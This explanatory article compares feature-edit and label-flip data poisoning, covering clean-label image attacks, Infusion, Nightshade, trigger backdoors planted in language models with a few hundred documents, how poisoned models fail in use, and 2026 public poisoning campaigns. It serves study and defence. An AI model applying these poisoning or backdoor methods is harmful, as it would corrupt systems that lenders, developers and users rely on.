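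Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) introduced Tabdoor, an attack that poisons training data, in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*. According to Nassiri and colleagues, it produced strong backdoors in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, and in XGBoost. *CatBack* extends such attacks to tables that mix numbers with categories such as occupation, and reports considerably better results than Tabdoor's, especially on complex datasets. It also describes an older attack on federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. That attack set each of the six least important features above the highest value in the dataset. An expert would be unlikely to look closely at those features, but a simple range check would catch the values.

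Tabdoor's clean-label variant comes closest to feature poisoning, because the attacker adds the trigger and keeps the true label. Keeping the true label makes a backdoor harder to plant, as the loan model shows. Suppose the trigger is a value in a column that is otherwise zero, so the column's weight starts at zero. In a linear model trained with squared error, each triggered record changes that weight in proportion to the trigger's value and to the record's residual, which is the score minus the label. Applicant A repaid and has a score of 0.87, so the residual is only −0.13, because income, debt and years in job already predict most of A's repayment. If the attacker instead adds the trigger to D, whose score is 0.04, and changes D's label to "yes", the residual is −0.96, and D's record raises the trigger's weight about seven times as much as A's would.

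An attacker restricted to true labels should therefore put the trigger on records that the model fits badly. Among the borrowers in the loan table who repaid, C has the lowest score, at 0.70. A trigger on C's record would push more than twice as hard as one on A's, but less than a third as hard as the relabelled record.

### Feature edits and label changes compared

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) estimated the fewest labels an attacker would have to change to reverse a linear classifier's decision on one case. They proved that finding the exact number is NP-complete, which makes it impractical for large tables, so they calculated upper and lower bounds. For the upper bound, they added many copies of the case to the training data with the label the attacker wanted, trained a classifier, and counted the original records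 it got wrong. Changing those records' labels makes the whole training set agree with the new classifier.

| Dataset | Training records | Average lower limit | Average upper limit | Wanted decision after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 (0.1%) | 2,542 (3.2%) | 33% |
| Loan prediction | 11,200 | 111 (1.0%) | 3,548 (31.7%) | 93% |

The last column shows how often the attack worked when the researchers changed the number of labels given by the upper limit and trained a new classifier. On the census data it usually failed, because the limit guarantees that a suitable classifier exists, but training may not find it. The count behind the 31.7% loan figure includes every record that a linear model would have misclassified anyway, so the high number may reflect a poor fit to the data rather than strong resistance to the attack.

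Gupta and colleagues don't give a matching figure for feature edits, but for a linear model with squared error, raising a feature by δ has about the same effect on the weights as lowering the label by wδ, where w is the feature's weight. This approximation ignores the part of the effect that depends on how badly the model fits the record. In the five-record example, raising the last feature value from 2 to 2.5 lowers the slope from 1 to 0.898, and lowering the last label from 2 to 1.5 lowers it to 0.9.

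In the loan model, income has a weight of 0.02 per thousand, so flipping one label has the same effect as changing income by 50 thousand, which is more than the gap between the highest and lowest incomes in the table. An edit of 3 thousand, about a quarter of a standard deviation, has only 6% of that effect. The attacker would need about 17 such edits, all in the same direction, to match one flip.

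Researchers usually measure the attacker's budget as a share of records, which favours label flipping because a flip always changes the label completely. Larger feature edits narrow the difference. If the attacker gives D all of A's feature values and keeps the "no", D becomes the same false record that flipping A's label would produce.

Nassiri and colleagues ran several attacks on the same datasets with equal budgets. When they flipped the labels of 20% of the context, TabICL's accuracy fell to 88.2% on one dataset and 86.9% on the other, while TabPFN's was still 98.9% and 99.6%. At the same budget, an attack that only selected genuine rows near the opposite class left both models above 99.5%. That attack changed no values, so these results don't show whether altering labels does more damage than altering features. The distribution of flipped labels also matters. Flipping 400 labels lowered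 TabPFN's accuracy by about one point or less, whereas in Alparslan's experiments a single wrongly labelled copy of the target changed most of the targeted predictions.

In the PDF malware experiments by Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, inserted records with carefully chosen features did far more damage than random copies with flipped labels. However, the attacker had optimised the features but not the choice of labels. A fair test, which none of these experiments ran, would let the same attacker optimise both kinds of change on the same existing records and would limit the feature edits to distances a reviewer would find plausible.

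## What damage has been measured in image and language models?

Experiments with photographs allow a fairer comparison of feature edits and false labels. Rosser and colleagues altered 100 existing training images without changing their labels, and separately replaced 100 images with mislabelled copies of the target image. The false labels generally did more damage, but in some trials the edits did nearly as much. These results are direct evidence that small feature edits can change a model's predictions. The same method had little effect on a language model, and the best-known attacks on language models insert whole documents rather than edit existing ones.

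### Infusion on photographs

Rosser and colleagues tested their method, Infusion, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cars, ships and frogs. They trained a small network on 45,000 of the photographs for ten epochs, or passes through the data. In each trial they picked a test photograph, such as one of a car, and a class they wanted the model to predict for it, such as "ship". They used influence estimates to find the 100 training images that did most to keep the model from predicting that class, then adjusted the pixels of those images in the direction that should make the prediction more likely. Finally, they took the model as it was after nine epochs and ran the tenth on the edited data.

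They repeated this for 200 photographs and all ten classes, a total of 2,000 trials. The probability of the chosen class rose in every trial, by 23 percentage points on average. The share of trials in which the model predicted the chosen class rose from 10% to 37%. It started at 10% because the model already predicted one of the ten classes for each photograph. In the 1,800 trials where the model initially predicted a different class, the edits changed its prediction to the chosen class 547 times (30%).

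The perfect record overstates the edits' effect, because any increase in probability counted as a success. The edits typically multiplied the odds of the chosen class by about 170. If a class starts with a probability of 0.01%, that raises it to about 1.7%, which is still far too small to alter the prediction. In 200 of the trials, the chosen class was the correct one, so some of the 547 changes may have fixed the model's mistakes.

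Besides the random noise mentioned earlier, which did almost nothing, the researchers compared Infusion with two kinds of false label, in 50 trials each. Replacing the single most influential image with a mislabelled copy of the test photograph did much less than Infusion, and replacing all 100 images this way did more. Infusion was much weaker when the researchers edited randomly selected images instead of the ones with the most suitable influence scores.

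One limitation of Infusion is that edits planned on one type of network often failed on another. Rosser and colleagues tested this with a residual network and a simpler convolutional network. Some edits raised the chosen class's probability by 20 to 50 percentage points on the other network, but the effect was weak overall, and weaker when they planned the edits on the residual network. Their charts show the best result for each pair of classes, so the typical effect was probably smaller.

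The effect also faded when the researchers retrained for longer, up to all ten epochs from scratch. Rosser and colleagues say there is no good evidence that current versions of the attack would survive full pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from general data) or the further training that follows. They call the edits to the photographs imperceptible but did not test whether reviewers would notice them.

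### Earlier attacks on image classifiers

Infusion follows several earlier attempts to change one prediction with correctly labelled images. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced feature collision, a feature-space attack of the kind described earlier. Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify a particular photograph of a fish as a dog. The attacker starts with a photograph of a dog and searches for the altered image x that minimises

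‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where t is the fish, b is the original dog, f converts an image into the network's internal representation and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term moves the image's representation towards that of the fish, and the second keeps the picture looking like the original dog. A reviewer will label it "dog". A model that learns to call this image a dog is then likely to call the fish a dog as well, because their representations are almost the same.

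One test used transfer learning, in which a developer takes an existing network and retrains only its final layer. Adding one altered image to the training data changed the targeted prediction in all 1,099 trials and lowered overall accuracy by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. The conditions favoured the attacker because the final layer had more weights (2,048) than training images (1,801) and could fit every image exactly, including the altered one.

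A single altered image was not enough when Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer. Retraining changed the early layers so that the altered image's representation moved back among those of its labelled class, while the target's stayed where it was. They had to add 50 altered images, each overlaid with a copy of the target at 30% opacity, to succeed about 60% of the time. In both settings they added images rather than editing existing records, so the results are only indirect evidence about edits to stored data.

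Feature collision also requires the attacker to know the victim's network, because two images with the same representation in one network usually have different ones in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) proposed the convex polytope attack to address this. It also adds altered images to the training set, typically five, made so that the target's representation is a weighted average of theirs. If a linear final layer classifies all five as dogs, it also classifies any weighted average of them as a dog, including the target. The altered images' representations can therefore be further from the target's, which leaves more room for differences between networks. Zhu and colleagues report success rates above 50% against networks the attacker had not seen, with 1% of the training set poisoned.

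Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a method that works when the victim trains a new network from scratch. It edits images that are already in the training set and keeps their labels, so it is feature poisoning in the strict sense. Gradient matching, the alignment method mentioned earlier, edits real dog photographs so that they stand in for the fish with the label "dog". The attacker minimises

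1 − cos(g₁, g₂)

where g₁ is the gradient that the mislabelled fish would produce, g₂ is the combined gradient of the edited dogs, and the cosine is 1 when the two point the same way. The attacker calculates this on a single trained surrogate. The attack succeeds if the gradients stay sufficiently aligned while the victim's own network trains.

Geiping and colleagues edited 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18, a common type of network. The feature-collision formula succeeded 1.25% of the time in the same setting. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, editing 0.05% of the images by at most 8 levels per pixel changed the chosen prediction in 80% of runs. The attack was less reliable against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose models the researchers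 could not inspect. Even with edits of up to 32 levels, the chosen class became the top prediction in only one of five runs.

These success rates depend heavily on how the victim trains the model. Developers usually crop and flip images at random during training so the model doesn't rely on exact positions. In one comparison by Geiping and colleagues, this reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 100% to 32.5%. The rate rose to 91% when the attacker accounted for random crops and flips when planning the edits.

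Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested the older attacks under conditions closer to normal practice. They first recreated each original experiment, then switched to a more common training algorithm and added random crops and flips. In a separate benchmark, they trained networks from scratch and let the attacker alter up to 500 images, changing each pixel by at most 8 levels.

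| Attack | Original conditions | Standard training methods | Benchmark, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 19% | 0.7% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

The benchmark figures are averages over three network designs, only one of which the attacker knew. When Geiping and colleagues ran the same benchmark, gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time on the known design and 8% on the design least similar to it.

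Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that some supposedly clean-label images were visibly distorted. Feature collision had made one cat unrecognisable. The attacks also depended heavily on the exact target photograph, and flipping it horizontally cut feature collision's success rate to 7%. An attacker who wants a camera to misidentify a particular car would need the attack to work from every angle, which is much harder than changing the prediction for one known photograph.

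An average can also hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to try to make a model misclassify each of 100 photographs of planes as each of the nine other classes. The attacker knew the model's design and altered 1% of the training data. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in all eight repetitions, while 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

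The hardest photographs to attack were those that a clean model classified correctly throughout training. For planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 most consistently classified photographs and 94% of the time on the 50 least consistent. The 94% figure is probably inflated, because a clean model already assigned some of those photographs to the attacker's target class. Across all ten classes, this happened for 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of photograph and target class. Xu and colleagues removed these pairs only for a later comparison. Consistency also predicted the attack's success poorly on a dataset with 200 classes and only 500 images per class.

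### Changing every image, and Nightshade

*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to publish photographs but stop anyone from training a useful model on them. The method adds a small pattern to every image, chosen to make the training loss as low as possible. The pattern predicts the label so well that learning other features would barely lower the loss further. The trained model then performs badly on photographs without the pattern.

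The same method would work on the loan table. If someone changed the last digit of every stored income to 7 for people who repaid and 3 for those who did not, no income would change by more than a few pounds and every label would still be correct. But a flexible enough model could predict repayment in the table perfectly from the last digit alone. It would then have no useful rule for new applicants, whose incomes can end in any digit.

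This is an indiscriminate attack that changes only features, but the attacker edits the whole dataset. If a fair share of the images are clean, the model can learn from those instead. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, found that simply converting images to greyscale or compressing them as JPEG files undid much of the damage from many attacks of this kind.

Nightshade targets text-to-image models, which learn from captioned pictures to produce images from written requests. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) designed it partly for artists who object to developers using their work without permission. It alters the pixels of a correctly captioned picture, such as a dog captioned "dog", so that the picture's internal representation resembles that of something else, such as a cat, while people still see a dog. A model that trains on enough of these pictures starts to produce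 cats when users ask for dogs. This is essentially feature collision, but it changes what the model draws for a word rather than how it classifies one photograph.

Shan and colleagues report that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used model, responds to a chosen prompt. The effect also spread to related concepts. So few images can do this because even an enormous training set contains relatively few examples of most concepts. As in the earlier example of a column with only four nonzero records, the rest of the dataset does nothing to dilute the edits.

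Nightshade keeps the captions accurate, so it is a clean-label attack. The artist edits an existing picture, but the developer receives a new record that is already poisoned, so the attack can count as either editing or insertion. Nightshade is closer to feature poisoning than associative poisoning is, because the associative poisoning experiments on image generators replaced whole pictures.

Later work has made the protection less secure. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to recognise the patterns that such tools add and then subtract them from the image. The network detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy. Purpose-built software may therefore be able to detect alterations that people cannot see, at least when the defender can use the same tool to produce examples.

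### Small edits to text

Text is harder to edit subtly than images. A pixel value can change from 120 to 121, but a language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a token such as "bee" has no slightly different version. Rosser and colleagues tested Infusion on text in two stages. In the first, they avoided this problem by not editing the text.

The Infusion researchers trained a small language model to apply a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. In 100 of the 30,000 training examples, they then changed the lists of numbers that represent the letters inside the model. They acknowledge that an attacker who controls only the text couldn't do this. Even with that advantage, they had trouble changing answers to which the model gave a high probability. In their printed example, the wrong answer they had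 chosen gained more probability than any other, but the right answer remained much more probable. They conclude that Infusion mainly strengthens behaviour the model has already partly learned.

The second experiment used real text edits. The researchers trained a language model with about 8 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of 2.12 million simple children's stories. They tried to make it predict one animal in place of another, for example "cat" where the next word should be "bee". For each pair of animals, they edited the 100 most suitable stories among the 64,000 used in the last 1,000 training steps, then repeated those steps. They changed about 19 tokens in each edited story, or 10% of its text.

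Across 90 pairs of different animals, the chosen animal usually became more likely, and it gained more probability than the eight animals the researchers had not chosen. But the effect was small. The chosen animal overtook the correct one at only about 0.1% of the positions tested, so a user would be unlikely to notice any difference.

A reader would notice the edits. In the paper's printed example, the method changed 30 of the 248 tokens in a story about a spinning birdcage, which now begins "Once upon a stern there one a st falls Ky". Rosser and colleagues point out that some replacements make sense, since the method removed several mentions of "cat" and added "bee" and "hive". Most of the others are nonsense because the method did not require the edited sentences to be readable. The researchers suggest that such edits might get past filters for unusual text, since they don't openly demonstrate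 the attacker's goal. The printed example looks like text those filters should catch, but the researchers did not test one.

A text edit can be subtle in at least three ways: it can change few tokens, read naturally, or preserve the meaning. In "The bee flew back to its hive", replacing "flew" with "went" does all three. Replacing "bee" with "bird" changes only one word and still reads naturally, but it changes the facts. Replacing "flew" with "falls" also changes only one word, but the sentence no longer reads naturally. Infusion's language experiment limited the number of edited stories, but the edited text neither reads naturally nor preserves the meaning. Restricting the attacker to natural replacements would leave fewer edits to choose from, which would probably weaken an effect that is already small.

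*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers who attack text classifiers often replace words with synonyms to keep the meaning. It argues that studies should measure how often people would disagree with the labels, rather than treat "clean-label" as a yes-or-no property. Most studies instead limit how noticeable the edit is, because collecting human judgements takes a lot of work.

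That approach suits a film review marked "positive", where the text is the feature and the mark is the label. In the stories, every token is both, because a language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. A changed word is a false label for the text before it and a false feature for the text after it. The TinyStories experiment therefore altered labels as well as features, even though the stories have no separate label column. Only the photograph experiment shows what Infusion can do when the labels stay the same.

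### Inserted documents

Attacks on language models have been far more successful when the attacker writes whole documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted a simple backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Adding 250 poisoned documents was enough at every model size, while 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

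The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the data in two further experiments. In one, the researchers continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Further training on clean text alone slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the poisoned and clean examples.

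These results provide very little evidence about subtle edits. Each poisoned document in the main experiment began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens, so anyone who opened one would see that something was wrong. The documents also demonstrated the exact behaviour the attacker wanted, whereas Infusion is designed to produce a behaviour without demonstrating it in the training data.

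The trigger also makes the task easier. If the phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, the model can't learn what should follow it from any number of clean ones. This would help explain why the required number of poisoned documents stays roughly constant, though Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples. An attacker who wants "cat" in place of "bee" has no such advantage, because the model learns how to use both words from thousands of ordinary stories. The figure of 250 documents therefore can't serve as an estimate of how many small edits would change a model's normal behaviour.

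*Gaperon* (2025) describes similar backdoors, planted on purpose in a family of French and English language models for researchers to study. The developers added 25,600 samples for each of two triggers, one that switches the output from English to French and one that switches it from English to German. The triggers still worked at a high rate after pretraining on trillions of tokens, although the model had seen each sample only once. This is good evidence that a backdoor can last through pretraining at a realistic scale, which nobody has shown for Infusion. But the developers used about a hundred times as many samples per trigger as Souly and colleagues needed, and they too inserted text instead of making small edits.

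*Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In its examples, a model put advertisements for NordVPN, a commercial privacy service, into its answers after training on poisoned items about organic chemistry. A reviewer who checked only the training items about internet privacy would not have found the cause. As in Infusion, the poisoned items concern a different subject from the answers they affect. The paper doesn't show that small changes to those items are enough, a question the garbled birdcage story also leaves open.

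## How would the damage show once the model is in use?

A model trained on a few altered records will usually work normally for most people and make the same mistake repeatedly for the rest. The attacker changed only the training data, so in use the model applies what it learned from false values to cases with true values. Its errors are therefore systematic, affecting the same kind of case in the same direction.

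In the loan table example, an attacker multiplied all six stored incomes by 1.2, which raised the decision tree's cut from 44.5 to 53.4 thousand. Suppose applicants declare their incomes truthfully, and that those who earn over 44.5 thousand would repay while the rest would not. The tree then wrongly refuses everyone who earns between 44.5 and 53.4 thousand, and it never approves anyone who would fail to repay. Because the mistakes all go in the same direction, they add up over many loans instead of partly cancelling out as random mistakes would.

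A lender that uses a poisoned model may never discover which applicants it wrongly refused, because they take out no loan and it can't learn that they would have repaid. Wrong approvals show up as missed payments, but often only after months or years.

### Test sets drawn from altered data

Lenders commonly test a model on records held back at random from the table that supplied the training data. If the attacker altered the table before that split, the held-back records contain the same kind of false values. For example, applicant C's income of 48 thousand appears as 57.6 thousand. The tree approves C, which matches the label, so the prediction counts as correct. The same tree would refuse a new applicant who really earns 48 thousand.

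In the five-record example, moving the four non-zero feature values 0.5 away from zero lowered the slope from 1 to 0.765. The model's mean squared error is about 0.012 on test records altered in the same way, but about 0.111 on true values, more than nine times as high.

A backdoor can slightly improve the test score. Suppose an attacker puts a trigger on 50 of 10,000 records, all from borrowers who repaid, and the lender holds back a fifth of the records for testing. About ten of the triggered records end up in the test set, where the model predicts "yes" and is right each time. The test set contains nobody who declares the trigger value and then fails to repay, so it can't reveal the backdoor.

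The lender can avoid these problems by testing on records from a source the attacker couldn't reach, such as payslips collected separately. Even then, a single average can hide severe damage to a small group.

### How an average hides a damaged group

Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases, and an attack raises its error to 60% in a group that makes up 1% of cases. The overall error is then

0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 60% = 5.55%

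On a test set of 2,000 cases, the expected number of errors rises from 100 to 111. The count typically varies by about 10 through chance alone (its standard error), so an undamaged model with a 5% error rate would make 111 or more errors about one time in seven.

| What the lender examines | Cases | Errors expected before | Errors expected after | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole test set | 2,000 | 100 | 111 | 1.1 |
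| The group's cases within that test set | 20 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| A test set built for the group | 400 | 20 | 240 | 50 |

The ordinary test set already contains enough evidence if the lender looks at the group's 20 cases. If the damage is milder, the lender needs a larger test set for the group. For example, if the group's error rose only to 15%, the 20 cases would contain about three errors instead of one, but an undamaged model would make three or more errors about 8% of the time. Among 400 cases, the number of errors would rise from about 20 to 60, an increase of about nine standard errors.

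The lender also has to know which group to examine. An attacker who edits records to resemble applicant G damages predictions for people who earn about 36 thousand and owe about 17 thousand. A breakdown by sex or age would spread those people across several categories and could miss the damage.

### Which groups are easiest to poison

Researchers at the University of Virginia investigated why some groups are easier to attack than others. They published an interactive article, *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, and extended the analysis in a later paper, *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023). In both studies, they attacked linear support vector machines by inserting new records whose features and labels they chose, so the results are only indirect evidence about feature edits. According to Rose and colleagues,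 earlier researchers had flipped labels at random and found that the loss of accuracy differed by up to 44% across ten groups.

In the interactive article, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using the Adult dataset of US census records. The researchers formed 4,338 groups by combining up to three attributes, such as education and type of work, and included only people who earned $50,000 or less. An attack succeeded if the model misclassified at least half of a group's test cases. A model trained on clean data already misclassified that many in 1,602 groups, which left 2,736 to attack.

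The attack on people who had never married took 1,490 inserted records, while the attack on divorced craft-repair workers took 281. These figures are upper limits, since a better attack might need fewer records. The clean model had classified everyone in both groups correctly.

The most useful predictor of how easily a group could be attacked was how much the attack would damage the model elsewhere. The researchers measured this by building a model that misclassified the group but otherwise fitted the data as well as possible, then comparing its loss on the clean data with that of the clean model. A smaller difference meant an easier attack. In artificial data with two features, a group at the edge of its class was easy to attack because the boundary could move past it without affecting many other records. One group in the middle of its class took more than 800 inserted records to attack,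 because the surrounding records counteracted the inserted ones, much as the Hessian describes in the influence formula.

Groups were also easier to attack if many people with the same attributes earned over $50,000, because those records already pushed the model toward the prediction the attacker wanted. But groups of similar size with similar shares of high earners still differed considerably, and two groups that differed only in relationship status had very different results. A lender can't use a simple demographic rule to tell which of its customers are most vulnerable.

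The loss comparison probably matters for feature edits too, because it depends on the clean data and the attacker's aim, not on how the attacker changes the data, but neither study tested this. A lender could calculate the loss differences for its own customers and build separate test sets for the groups with the smallest ones.

Checking every group is possible but produces false alarms. Suppose each of the 4,338 groups had 20 test cases and a true error rate of 5%. Flagging every group with four or more errors would produce about 70 false alarms. A threshold of eight errors would almost never produce one and would still usually catch a group with a 60% error rate, but it would miss nearly all groups with a 15% error rate.

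### Warning signs and innocent causes

Errors concentrated in one group are the most direct sign of a targeted attack, but they are also common without an attack. The hospital model that Koh and Liang studied failed on children because the training data contained almost none. A change in the world can also concentrate errors in one group. If a town's main employer closes, a lender will see many wrong approvals there, even though every stored value was true when recorded.

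Poor calibration is another possible sign. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, about 80% of the applicants it scores at an 80% chance of repaying do repay. Edits that flatten the relationship between income and repayment push the scores towards the middle, so safe borrowers repay more often than predicted and risky ones less often. Suppose a lender uses logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and an attack shrinks that sum by a fifth. An applicant whose true chance of repaying is 88% then gets a score of 83%, and one whose true chance is 12% gets 17%.

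Ordinary measurement error produces the same pattern. If a lender trained its model on applicants' estimates of their incomes and now gets exact figures from employers, the scores will be too close to the middle. A recession would instead lower repayment rates across the whole range of scores.

A calibration check can also miss a damaged group. Suppose a model predicts a 90% chance of repayment for a group of applicants, but only 40% of them repay. If they make up 2% of all applicants with that score, the repayment rate at that score falls only from 90% to 89%.

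Changes in feature importance are harder to interpret. When an attacker raised D's income from 41 to 58 thousand, the decision tree switched from using income to using years in job. An honest correction to the same record could have had the same effect, because both features had separated the borrowers equally well. Features that carry similar information often swap places in the importance ranking when a team retrains a model. A large shift in a ranking that has been stable for years is more suspicious, but a supplier who starts including mortgages in the debt column could cause that too. An attack on a few hundred people may barely affect the ranking.

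The fourth sign is a sudden change after retraining. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview that draws on his work at Google, Bursztein (2018) recommends comparing a new model with its predecessor, for example by running both on the same traffic. He also recommends a "golden" dataset of carefully chosen cases that every new model must classify correctly before release. Running both models on identical cases makes small changes easier to see. In the example with 2,000 test cases, the lender could look at the 11 or so cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and might notice that they all concern similar people.

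New software, different settings or new random starting values can also make two versions of the model disagree. To narrow down the cause, the lender can use the new software to retrain the model on the old data. If the change disappears, the new data probably caused it, but the problem might be an accidental error rather than an attack. If the attacker altered the first model's data too, or spread the edits over many months, there may be no sudden change.

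None of these signs can establish that an attack took place. The lender would have to compare the stored values with independent records and then find out who changed them and why.

### What happens when the lender retrains

New data can dilute the damage. Suppose an attacker edited 200 of 10,000 records, and the lender adds 10,000 clean ones every year. The edited share falls from 2% to 1% after one year and to 0.4% after four, and the effect on a simple model falls roughly in proportion. If the lender trains only on the last three years of loans, the edited records eventually drop out of the training data.

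New records dilute edits to a rare feature only if they contain that feature. Damage can also last longer if a team continues training the existing model instead of training a new one, because training then starts from the poisoned parameters. In the language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly.

A model's own decisions can also preserve the damage. Suppose the lender using the tree with its cut at 53.4 thousand keeps the altered records and adds the true incomes and outcomes of everyone it approves, all of whom earn more than 53.4 thousand and repay. When the lender retrains the tree, the new cut goes midway between the highest income marked "no", which is D's false income of 49.2 thousand, and the lowest marked "yes". If there are many applicants, the lowest "yes" is just above 53.4 thousand, so the cut falls to about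 51.3 thousand.

In the following years, the cut falls to about 50.3 and then 49.7. It keeps approaching 49.2 but never goes below it, so the lender keeps refusing people who earn between 44.5 and 49.2 thousand for as long as D's altered record stays in the table. Those applicants would repay, but the lender never lends to them and so never collects the records that would show this. It could break this cycle by approving a few applicants below the cut and tracking whether they repay, at the risk of losing money on some of them.

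### Cases outside the laboratory

Spam filters provide some of the clearest examples of real poisoning attempts. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in the laboratory that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, an open-source filter, useless. Bursztein describes at least four large-scale attempts to mislead Gmail's filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". These attacks targeted labels rather than features, and Bursztein doesn't report that they damaged the filter.

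The closest case to feature poisoning involves VirusTotal, a service where people share suspicious files. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists the case in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Someone had used a program that rewrites code to produce many variants of one file and uploaded them within a short time. The variants shared 74% to 98% of their code, and all had the same compile time.

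Several security companies started classifying the files as that ransomware, even though most of the files would not run. The attacker altered the files' contents and left the labelling to others, but the files were new records, not edits to stored ones. The labels also described the files' origin better than their behaviour, so it is debatable whether this was a clean-label attack. MITRE states that the files poisoned the data that models used to recognise the ransomware, but its record includes no measurement of lost accuracy. MITRE lists the attacker as unknown, so the motive is also unclear.

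MITRE's catalogue also contains a case with obvious harm. Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, and users coordinated to send it racist and offensive messages. Some used a command that made Tay repeat whatever they wrote. Tay began to use similar language with other people, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. The users added whole messages that were plainly abusive, so the case provides little evidence about small edits.

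In another case, a security researcher found that a misconfigured server let anyone register for the private code repository of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. According to MITRE, the repository contained credentials for cloud storage holding 70,000 video samples, and an attacker with access to training data could have caused misclassifications in the finished system. Nobody is known to have altered anything, but such access would let an attacker edit existing records, which the spammers and Tay's users could not do.

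### The public campaigns of 2026

In 2026, several groups openly tried to corrupt the material that AI companies collect from the web. Futurism described one project, Poison Fountain, which The Register had reported on in January. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages, and the links lead AI companies' web crawlers to code containing deliberate errors. The project adds complete documents instead of making small edits to existing ones. Futurism noted that nobody yet knew how many sites would take part or whether companies could easily filter out the code. It reported no damage to any model.

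Another campaign visibly affected an AI system's output, though probably not through training. Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai posted a false story that President Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated the story for a time. The mistake appears to have been corrected since. The A.V. Club's *Pranksters successfully trick DuckDuckGo's AI into telling people Trump died of rabies* adds that a fake news site had published its own version, which may have made the story look confirmed.

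The false answer appeared within days of the supposed death, which suggests that the system found the posts through a web search and drew on them. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a similar hoax, quoting a journalist who published a page claiming that he was a champion hot-dog eater. Google's chatbot repeated the claim in less than 24 hours. Although the title refers to training data, ordinary retraining is unlikely to explain so fast a change. In both cases the false text affected the answer without changing the model's parameters, as the altered rows did in the experiments on tabular foundation models.

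The evidence about the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, has the same difficulty. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, found that popular chatbots repeated the network's narratives in as many as 33% of cases around the turn of 2025, according to the researcher Mateusz Łabuz in Forsal.pl's Polish news article *Czy można zmanipulować sztuczną inteligencję?*. ExecutiveGov, a US trade publication, mentions separate research in which chatbots cited websites linked to the network. These citations suggest the chatbots looked up at least some of the material while answering. The answers could still mislead users, but they don't show how much false material the models had learned in training.

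Artists have also published pictures altered with Nightshade, which changes the pixels but leaves the captions accurate. This is the campaign most similar to feature poisoning, but its effect on commercial models is unknown. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian summary of an article by the technology site MakeUseOf, concludes that nobody can prove that AI poisoning is widely effective. It notes that large AI companies rarely comment and that OpenAI is one of the few to acknowledge having encountered attempts.

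TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that commercial chatbots are hard to poison because their developers filter and review the training data. It suggests that models in hospitals, banks and government agencies may be more vulnerable, because they often rely on narrower datasets with fewer security checks. This is plausible, since a few edits make up a larger share of a small dataset, but the article gives no example of such an attack.

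No one showed in any of these cases that an attacker had edited feature values in an existing training set and damaged a model in use, so the field evidence on feature poisoning is very limited. The cases that came to light were conspicuous. Spammers sent huge numbers of false reports, the ransomware files all had the same compile time, and the members of r/poisonai posted in public. Someone who changed 200 incomes in a bank's database would leave far fewer clues, and the bank would have little reason to publish the incident if it found out.

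This bias could be large. Suppose investigators discover nine in ten conspicuous attacks but only one in a hundred subtle ones. If there were ten conspicuous attacks and a hundred subtle ones, the public record would show about nine conspicuous cases and one subtle case. But a lack of subtle cases could equally mean that few people have tried such attacks, since an attacker who can reach a bank's database may find it easier to steal money or data directly.

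## Which defences work, and at what cost?

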